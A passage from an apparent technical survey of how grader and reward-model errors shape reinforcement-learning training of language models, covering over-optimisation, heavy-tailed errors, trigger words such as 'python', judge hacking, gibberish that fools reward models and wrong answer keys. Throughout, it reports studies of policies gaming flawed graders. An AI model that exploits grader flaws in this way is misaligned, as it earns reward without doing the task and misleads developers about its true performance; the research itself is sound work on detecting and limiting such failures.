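Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of size on its own. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and a KL penalty, using a small reward model as grader, and measured true performance with a stronger reward model that played no part in training. In some runs they raised the absolute value of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. With the 8th power, a reward of 0.5 becomes about 0.004 and a reward of 2 becomes 256.

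With the stretched rewards, the grader's reward generally kept rising as the policy drifted, while the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. Stretching the rewards would not have affected best-of-N, which uses only their order. So accuracy at ranking responses isn't enough to show that a grader is safe to train against.

They got steadier results by replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. In one version, a response's weight rises in proportion to its reward above some threshold instead of exponentially. If ordinary responses are one point above the threshold, a 10-point error multiplies a response's relative weight by 11, rather than by 22,000 under KL.

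The stretching was artificial, and Zhang and colleagues say that commonly used reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view after examining two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

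Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model gave an average score of 43.78 to meaningless text optimised against it, compared with 17.48 for reference answers by GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens. A sample of ordinary responses, or even of random text, can therefore miss the largest errors. Whether a policy that starts from normal language would ever produce such text is a separate question.

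### Larger errors on worse responses

Heavy tails aren't the only danger. Even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N fail if they are larger on bad responses than on good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let correct responses have an average score μ꜀ and standard deviation σ꜀, and let wrong ones have a lower average μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The wrong side catches up at roughly

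N = exp[(μ꜀ − μ_w)² ÷ 2(σ_w − σ꜀)²].

When N is small, the averages decide the contest and correct responses usually win. The highest score in a large sample depends more on the spread, so wrong responses eventually win. Suppose correct responses average 2 points more than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong responses have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 2, the crossover comes at about 7. (The formula is approximate, and it ignores how common correct responses are.)

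Average measures of a grader's quality can miss the effect of error size. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where errors were larger on worse responses, the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, but the true quality of best-of-N selections began to fall as N increased.

They tested learned reward models on real tasks, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Such failures were rare and all occurred in programming. But, as their theorem implies, a pool of 32 responses can hardly reveal a fault in the top thousandth of scores. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline in accuracy when given both question and answer. When they gave one of the models only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower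 at N = 256.

### Over-optimising a reward model

The standard measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define the true reward. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against those. As optimisation continued, the true reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves to the gain in true reward:

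- for best-of-N, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d)

Here the fitted constants α and β measure the initial gain and the later damage, respectively. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above.) The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 nats for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the true reward reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

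Gao and colleagues show that independent Gaussian errors would waste some of the optimisation but never make the true reward fall, so the fall needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues found reward models that looked light-tailed, and so suggest that the errors depend on the true reward. I find that more plausible than heavy tails as an explanation for ordinary reward models, and the work on larger errors for worse responses shows one way it could happen. But nobody has measured the errors in the original experiment closely enough to settle it.

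Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a rule for the amount of data, which the earlier study had left unclear. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Drifting further helps only while K is below about log M. After that, the data can't support any more improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 40%.

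The experiments tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. When the comparisons were free of errors, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%). The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, although the fit was somewhat looser. The experiments imitated training with best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't confirm the rule for policies that actually learn.

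### When good and bad responses score too close together

A grader can also do harm by scoring responses too similarly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if the rewards for a policy's likely responses have low variance, policy-gradient training is slow even when the grader ranks every pair correctly. The gradient shrinks with the variance, and it can't recover quickly because its rate of change shrinks too. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

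Experiments training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against several reward models adjusted to a common scale confirmed the effect. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. True reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, including one that ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.630. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, although these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

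The advantage of high variance may not last. Razin and colleagues found that, with enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model than under the true reward itself, and sometimes fell. Large differences between scores speed up learning, but they also speed up the learning of whatever the grader gets wrong. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out a change that shrinks every gap by the same factor. It can't restore gaps that have shrunk more than others.)

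### What a cap changes

The simplest way to limit error size is to cap the reward. If the maximum is 1, a worthless response that would have earned 10 gets only 1. A cap rules out the heavy-tailed case, as Kwa and colleagues note.

How much a cap helps depends on the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose every other response earns 0 and the over-rewarded ones start at 0.1% of the output. With β = 1, the best policy under a cap of 1 produces them 0.27% of the time. With β = 0.1, a capped reward of 1 has the same effect as the 10-point error had before, and their share again reaches 96%. In best-of-N, the capped error ties with any response that deserves full marks, but it is still selected if the sample contains no such response.

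A cap can also remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, where a few very large gains and losses matter a great deal. Clipped rewards would penalize a ruinous loss no more than a large one. A tight cap also reduces the variance in reward among good responses, which slows learning, as Razin and colleagues describe.

Even where a cap does no harm, a few errors can cause near-total failure. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that move between states of an environment, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. It measures *regret*, the true reward lost compared with a policy that knows the true rewards. If any pattern of errors is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. This is because every possible environment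 has a counterpart in which the good states are bad and the bad states are good, but errors make the observed rewards the same. A policy that does well in one therefore does badly in the other.

Their second result allows errors in only two states and makes the environment easy in other ways. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states have a reasonable true reward. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and the errors make the worst state appear best and the best appear worst. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the worst state and loses 0.999 of a possible 1 point at every step, although the error averages only about 0.002 points per state. An agent designed to allow for wrong rewards can do just as badly, because it can't tell from its observations which rewards are wrong.

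This is a worst case, and it assumes that the agent explores every state and then settles on one. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that every error is small, but rejected this because it didn't fit their examples, such as a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling a lagoon while losing every race. If no error were larger than ε, a policy that maximised observed reward could lose at most 2ε per step. Capping observed reward at the top of the normal range doesn't guarantee this limit, because an error can still be as large as the whole range.

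A cap also leaves the error rate and the pattern of errors unchanged. Egashira and colleagues rigged a pass/fail grader to accept the word "python", and the policy collapsed even though no mistake was worth more than one point.

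## Patterned errors: what systematic mistakes do to training

The grader that accepted "python" ruined its policy because its errors depended on something the policy wrote. The rate and size of the errors don't explain the failure.

### Random and systematic errors, formally

Write x for the task, y for the response, r* for the true reward and r for the grade, with both rewards either 0 or 1. A grader's errors are random if

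P(r | x, y, r*) = P(r | r*).

This equality states the earlier definition in symbols. Given the true reward, the chance of each grade does not depend on the task or the response. Errors are systematic if the equality fails for some tasks or responses. Egashira and colleagues make the same distinction. A systematic error need not happen every time. For example, a grader's errors are systematic if it accepts half of the wrong responses that contain a certain word and rejects all other wrong responses.

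Let a(x, y) be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong response y to task x. A policy's false-positive rate is the average of a(x, y) over the wrong responses the policy writes. With random errors, a(x, y) is the same for every wrong response, so the average stays constant whatever the policy does. With systematic errors, a(x, y) varies between responses, so the rate depends on both the grader and the policy, and it can change as training changes which wrong responses the policy writes. This is how the false-positive rate of the patterned grader in the median example could rise from 5% to 100% while its tests stayed the same.

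The definition applies to each grade separately, so random errors can still come in clumps. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the grades in a group together, but they made a new random draw each time a problem came up, so every problem and response was equally likely to have its grade reversed.

Natural errors also cluster. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small Qwen model write eight responses to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. A checker's errors on responses in the same group had a correlation of 0.53. Eight grades with that correlation carry about as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent grades. The correlation was nearly 0.7 for answers containing square roots or intervals and about zero for answers with units, which suggests that the form of the answer is partly responsible. But a pooled correlation like this also rises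 if the checker errs more on hard problems, and Xin does not separate the two causes.

### Patterns in the task and patterns in the response

GRPO compares responses to the same task, so an error that depends only on the task affects every response in the comparison. Take the group of eight median programs again, three of them correct. If the test machinery crashes and fails all eight, or passes all eight, they get the same grade and the policy learns nothing from them. If someone has swapped pass and fail for this task, every advantage changes sign, as in a whole-group flip, but the fault is permanent, so the update pushes the wrong way every time the task comes up. In milder cases the grader errs more often on some tasks than on others, and the J analysis applies to each task separately. The policy can't seek out or avoid such errors, because it doesn't choose its tasks.

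It does choose its responses. Suppose a grader accepts anything that contains a trigger and grades everything else correctly.

| | Contains the trigger | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong response | 1 | 0 |

Only wrong responses without the trigger go unrewarded, so a policy can get the reward either by solving the task or by producing the trigger. Once a response contains the trigger, being correct adds no reward. As the trigger spreads, more and more groups contain only rewards of 1, which removes the comparison that should teach the policy to solve the task. The comparison is most harmful when every accepted response in a group is wrong, because all the positive advantage then goes to wrong responses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that this also happens with ordinary test suites, in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one accepted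 program.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues used decimal sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps each with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four responses to each, so they could track the true reward and the error rates from the training responses.

They sort the outcomes into three kinds. In a *delay*, the true reward lags behind that of an error-free run but ends up close to it. In a *plateau*, it rises but levels off well short of the error-free run. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved on a single try.

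| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
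| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%, but the untrained Qwen model solved 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely wording more often. The plateau of 64.3% therefore reflects less improvement than the starting scores suggest. The word "delay" also understates the harm in some of the OLMo results. With half of its correct answers rejected at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the error-free run when training stopped.

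The two trigger words had such different effects because each policy learned the whole way of responding that tended to come with its word, rather than just adding the word to its usual answer. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to work through the sum, mostly correctly. Responses that mentioned Python usually contained a short program, which the model couldn't run, followed by a made-up output. Rewarding mentions of Python therefore taught the policy to write these programs and outputs instead of doing the arithmetic.

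With the 10% tolerance, the policy learned to give answers close to the correct ones, which required no trick. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every response then earned a 1, so the rewards gave the policy little more to learn from.

The tolerance experiment also shows most clearly why a grader shouldn't be judged by its initial error rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the band of accepted answers, so that the grader accepted errors on only one side of the true value. This grader accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, yet it did more harm, especially to OLMo. They suggest that it teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. With a two-sided band, a policy with unreliable arithmetic is most likely to be rewarded if its answers center on the true value, which is in the middle of the band. With a one-sided band, the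 true value is at the edge, so answers centered slightly to the accepted side are more likely to be rewarded.

The main runs had the same outcomes when repeated with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. The effects were different for a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the word "python" during training, so the error tied to that word had no effect. But tolerance errors, which had only stalled the other models, made this one collapse at every threshold tested except the smallest.

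### Why false negatives do less damage

In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. At first it rejected nearly every correct answer, so J was barely above zero. Training started slowly but recovered. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which stopped the detector from classifying them as English. The false-negative rate then fell quickly, and both policies improved at the sums.

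The asymmetry arises because false negatives can only push the average reward below the true reward, while false positives can only push it above. If a grader makes only false negatives, a policy with an average reward of 90% must be solving at least 90% of the problems. If it makes only false positives, a policy can reach 100% without solving any.

This protection works only if the policy can find some correct response that the grader accepts. If the grader rejects every response in one subject, the policy learns nothing about that subject, however long training lasts. Learning around the error can also give the policy behavior that few developers would want, such as answering arithmetic questions in Chinese because of a bug in the grader.

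Combining two errors gave results that could not have been predicted from either one alone. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected answers in English and accepted answers with "Certainly", and that rejected answers meeting both conditions. This only delayed Qwen's learning, because Qwen wrote in Chinese and so rarely used "Certainly". OLMo kept writing in English and collapsed completely, although the "Certainly" error alone had only made it plateau.

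### Two predictors

If the habit that comes with a trigger decides the outcome, it should be possible to see trouble coming. Egashira and colleagues propose looking at two things in the starting policy. One is how often the trigger appears. The other is its *conditional advantage*, which measures how well the responses containing the trigger do on true reward. To compute it, they work out every response's advantage using a perfect grader and average over the responses that contain the trigger:

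C(t) = average of A*(y) over responses y that contain t.

In the group of eight with three correct responses, the true advantage is +1.29 for a correct response and −0.77 for an incorrect one. If four responses contain the trigger and two of those are correct, the conditional advantage is (2 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.77) ÷ 4, or +0.26. If only one of the four is correct, it is −0.26.

They then took about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses, and trained a policy with each one as a trigger for false positives. These four cases show the pattern:

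| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, whether or not they were common at first. These phrases appear in legitimate working ("add 740.756 to the result"), so they became more common as the policy improved. Wrong answers containing them then also earned full reward, and progress stopped.

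When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. "Let me verify" disappeared as the policy got better at arithmetic, and did no harm. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt's instructions, was about twice as common, and the policy ended up repeating those instructions over and over instead of answering.

These four cases don't fit Gupta and Joshi's claim that the drop in performance follows the product of the two predictors. "To the result" has the highest product, yet it ended well below "let me verify", whose product is negative. Considering frequency and the sign of the conditional advantage separately fits the cases better.

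The evidence is suggestive but narrow, because each phrase had only one run, on one task. Even the rarest phrases appeared in about 13 of the 256 responses in the first step, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that a policy produces once in ten thousand responses.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient training in a simplified setting with a single task and exact gradients. It proves that wrong rewards on improbable responses have almost no effect on the policy, even when every possible response contributes to the update. This follows from the softmax slowdown for rare behaviours described earlier. But the guarantee covers a rare trigger only up to a chosen training time, and the probability it requires shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

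Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. When a mediocre response is much more likely than an excellent one, partial credit for the mediocre response can keep the policy near it for a very long time, so wrongly giving it a low reward speeds up learning. Egashira's tolerance band produced the opposite error, giving full reward to answers that were only close.

None of this amounts to a theory of patterned errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has yet extended the equations for random errors to errors that depend on the response.

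### Triggers that pay only sometimes

In the experiments so far, the grader accepted every wrong response that contained the trigger. Egashira and colleagues also tried versions in which it accepted only some of them. When it accepted 80% of wrong responses containing "python", training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen policy at first behaved as it had before, then began to recover after about 100 steps and finished below the error-free run. When the grader accepted 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

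Neither predictor can explain this, because lowering the reward for the trigger doesn't change how often the starting policy writes "python" or how well those responses do on true reward. It changes the size of the trigger's reward relative to the reward for an honest attempt.

They also tested whether occasional correct grades could undo the damage, by using a perfect grader on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten turned a plateau into something close to a delay. For "python", the policy still collapsed at that rate, though a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse took a perfect grader on every second step.

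In most of these runs the policy kept the trigger anyway, and the flawed grader's false-positive rate still rose to nearly 100%. The policy learned to both produce the trigger and solve the sum. The flawed grader then gave every response a 1, so its steps had no effect, and the policy learned only from the perfect grader. The true reward had recovered, but the flawed grader would still have accepted a wrong answer from the policy.

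### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key causes a different kind of patterned error, because the error depends on both the task and the response. If the key has 31 for a problem whose answer is 41, the grader rejects correct responses and accepts those that answer 31, but only on this problem.

The effect of such a key depends on whether the policy ever makes the same mistake. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong key *inactive* if the policy never produces it, in which case every response scores 0 and the problem is wasted. They call a key *active* if the policy sometimes produces it, in which case training reinforces the mistake.

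Even inactive keys hurt training when problems are scarce. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% when a tenth of the problems had inactive keys and 36.1% when half did.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied active keys. They started with wrong keys that Shao and colleagues had built for *Spurious Rewards* from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found that 16.4% of these "wrong" keys were acceptable, either because the problem had more than one valid answer or because the original checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed those keys and trained the same model on the rest.

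Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, and no share was harmless. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%.

The result with 100% wrong keys is a problem for the J analysis. That grader rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and accuracy should have collapsed. Instead, the trained policy did better than the starting model on single tries, though worse when each model had several tries. It came out between 1.2 and 5.6 points behind a policy rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. J averages over all good and all bad responses, and that average misses what the policy can carry over from one problem to the next. Writing a complete solution and boxing the answer pays on every problem. A specific wrong number pays on one. (Some caution is in order, since this is the same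 model that improved on MATH-500 with random rewards.)

Keys that were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did far more damage, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. The policy rarely matches such a key, but when a lucky guess is the only accepted response in a group of 16, it has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Performance probably fell because training strongly reinforced whatever the policy was doing when it guessed the number.

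Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, directly tested whether it matters how many tasks accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications, a setup small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer at every step. The grader always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so the number of grader errors stayed constant. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

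| | Share of rewards going to wrong answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each problem accepts a different wrong answer | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All problems accept the same wrong answer | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The starting model's share was 12.8%, so training suppressed the scattered errors. When the grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer less likely. Because all problems share the same parameters, the answer also becomes less likely on the problem where the grader accepts it. When the grader accepts the answer on every problem, there are no rejections to make it less likely. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters.

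The slight rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is not reliable, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference between scattered and shared errors was much more consistent, and it grew when the learning rate was tripled. Repairs to the grader that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 points, depending on which errors were removed.

This helps explain why wrong keys erode accuracy while "python" destroys it. The word earned reward on every problem, whereas each wrong key did so on only one. Gupta and Joshi therefore class these wrong keys as errors that the policy cannot exploit. That is reasonable if exploiting means finding one habit that works everywhere, but less so for individual problems, where the policy did learn to give the rewarded answer. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct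 ones, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give.

Human mistakes have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on corrected ones. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the originals.

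### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

If the pattern of errors matters this much, improving a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of responses may not improve training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a case where it did not.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage grader. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and an AI judge with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked every answer it rejected. They tried the judge both off the shelf and after training it specifically to check answers. On a fixed set of responses, the trained judge recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49% before training, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

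The policies told a different story:

| Grader | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules and the original judge | 57.3% |
| Rules and the specially trained judge | 55.6% |

These are the best scores from each run, so they leave out the worst results. After about 450 steps with the specially trained judge, the training reward rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, which served as a reference grader, fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce certain responses that the judge accepted despite their having no mathematical content, and its accuracy then collapsed.

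The fixed test could not have shown this, because its responses came from models that were trying to solve the problems. A policy writes that kind of response at the start of training, and the damage came from a kind it wrote only later. When Huang and colleagues tested the judges on deliberately misleading text, one class of it fooled the judge 35% of the time after the special training, up from 22% before.

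Accuracy isn't harmful in itself, though. Another judge in the study, which gives a verdict without reasoning first, was more accurate than both versions, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the reference grader's throughout training.

A judge's accuracy on fixed data is a rough guide to how easily it will be fooled during training, as Wang (2026) suggests in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. For each pairing, Wang measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones before training, and how far its false-positive rate later rose from its starting value towards 100%. Better judges tended to be fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69, though with only 12 pairings the true figure could plausibly be anywhere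 from −0.94 to −0.14.

Against the smaller policy, even the best judge's false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%, and one weaker judge's rose from 45% to 99%. The mistakes they accepted were mostly ordinary, such as a clear, well-organised solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. No policy trained against the judges gained more than 4 points of accuracy on new problems. When the correct answers set the reward, the larger policy gained about 5 points, but the smaller one still showed no clear gain, so its lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges.

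Two of the larger judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were almost equally accurate before training. They scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 83% and 84% of the time. But during training, one judge's false-positive rate rose 85% of the way to its maximum, and the other's rose 67% of the way.

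## Learnability: whether the policy finds and repeats the pattern

A grader's errors can follow a strict pattern that no policy learns. For example, training against the grader described earlier, which accepts wrong programs based on their length, would look much like training against random errors.

To learn a pattern, a policy must sometimes produce the trigger, and the extra reward must stand out from the other variation in reward. The update must strengthen the trigger itself rather than something that happened to come with it, and the resulting habit must also be rewarded on new tasks. With the length grader, the policy often produces the trigger and receives a full point for each accepted program, but it still learns nothing about length from the errors.

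### Finding the trigger

Each of the decimal-sum runs by Egashira and colleagues produced 128,000 responses. If a trigger appears with constant frequency f, a run of N responses contains it N × f times on average, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

| Initial frequency | Expected appearances in 128,000 responses | Chance of appearing at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,280 | practically certain |
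| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 72% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.013 | 1.3% |

An error that only one in ten million responses triggers will therefore almost never matter in a run of this size, but it could in a larger one. Reflection's training campaign included more than 100 million attempts, so it would contain about ten such responses if the trigger were equally common across all its tasks.

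A trigger that turns up 13 times in a run may still be rare when the run ends, because behaviours that start out rarer take longer to become common. Suppose two triggers have the same constant reward advantage over everything else the policy does, but one starts in 1 in 20 responses and the other in 1 in 10,000. Under the plain replicator equation, the rarer one takes about three times as long to reach half of all responses. With the softmax slowdown for rare behaviours, it takes about 400 times as long. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces that to about 24 times if only the trigger earns any reward, because the trigger then gets a very large advantage whenever it appears.

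### Standing out from other variation

Suppose an AI judge scores essays out of 10 and adds 0.2 points to any essay that ends with a quotation. Essays differ in quality, so their scores have a standard deviation of 2. The average score of 13 essays with a closing quotation will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √13, or about 0.55, which is nearly three times the bonus. Their average therefore has a 36% chance of falling below that of all essays despite the bonus, in which case training makes closing quotations rarer. With 400 such essays, that chance is about 2%.

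Training updates add up like the observations in a statistical test. The number of appearances needed to learn an error grows with the inverse square of the bonus, so halving the bonus quadruples that number. An error that is rewarded only some of the time is harder to learn for the same reason. In the decimal-sum experiment, the policy ignored "python" when the word was rewarded half the time.

### Reinforcing the trigger, and carrying it to new tasks

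When the length grader accepts a wrong program of 420 characters, the update reinforces everything written in that program, including its variable names, loop and mistaken formula, but not the length itself. The next accepted program may have 380 characters and share none of these features. To exploit the rule, a policy would have to plan the exact length of a program while writing it, and the update does not push it toward doing so. A trigger such as an opening phrase is much easier to reinforce, because the same few tokens occur in every response that earns the extra reward.

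The habit also has to pay on more than one task. Li and colleagues, whose tiny model learned multiplication against a grader with one accepted wrong answer per problem, derive a rough threshold for this. Let V be the share of all responses that pass, and u the share of tasks on which the grader accepts a particular wrong answer. On those tasks the answer scores 1 − V above average, and on the others it scores V below average. If the pass rate is the same on every task, the policy gives the answer equally often on each, and updates carry over equally between them, the average push is

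u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

If the grader accepts a wrong answer on 30% of tasks, the policy will learn to give that answer more often while its overall pass rate is 10%, and less often once its pass rate reaches 60%. The same error can therefore be learnable early in training but not later.

Real policies give wrong answers more often on some problems than on others, and this affects whether training suppresses those answers. When the starting model gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on all problems, training suppressed it even if the grader accepted it on half of them. When the model gave its wrong answers mostly on problems where the grader accepted them, there were fewer rejections to push them down. The size of each update also mattered. For wrong answers that the grader accepted on only one problem, all ten runs suppressed them at the three smallest learning rates and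 made them more common at the two largest.

### Weak tests that did little measurable harm

Researchers planted most of the patterned errors described so far, and they had reason to choose ones that a policy could find. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang looked at errors that come with the tests in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per task.

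Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, on 250 of these tasks. One set of runs used the original tests as the grader, and the other used the extra tests. Both sets had five runs of 400 steps and used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computing. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

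The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the runs with the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. The models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set beforehand for an acceptable loss.

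This is only limited reassurance, because neither side learned much. On the two groups of held-out tasks, the models improved by between 1.6 and 2.9 points over the starting model. A true gap at the top of the interval would be between a quarter and a half of that gain.

Part of the 8.37-point difference comes from the extra tests rejecting acceptable programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as a defective extra test, an input that the task didn't allow, or a time limit.

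False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the policy had been learning to exploit the tests, this share should have risen more.

### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. In the earlier median example, answer tables stayed a constant share of *rewarded* programs even as the false-positive rate rose to 100%. A flat share of rewarded programs is therefore what one would expect if the grader filters what the model already writes, but it doesn't mean that the false-positive rate stayed the same.

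Zhang checked whether the mistakes existed before training by taking 11 kinds of wrong output that the tests had repeatedly rewarded and sampling fresh programs from the untrained models. Among the wrong programs that passed the original tests, 9 of the 11 kinds were at least as common before training as after it when averaged across model families, and 7 of the 11 were when all samples were pooled. The rewarded mistakes also did not converge on one trick. On the task that produced the most of them, no two of the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were the same.

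Two features of the errors help explain why they did not grow. First, if a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, they get the same reward and the same advantage, so the comparison does not favour the wrong one. Second, the weak spots were specific to particular tasks, so a wrong program that passed the three tests for one task was no use on another. On the 77 training tasks where a check before training had found weak tests, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

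Zhang repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models. The false-positive share stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. New 800-step runs with both families also showed no growth in the share, but only the DeepSeek result is strong evidence that it doesn't grow. The Llama runs varied so much that a rise of about four points would have gone undetected roughly 63% of the time.

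All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the programs were short, and the longer runs reused the same 250 tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists these test errors as ones the policy cannot exploit. It would be safer to say that the policy did not exploit them, since the evidence covers a few small models over at most 800 steps.

### A shortcut that works on every puzzle

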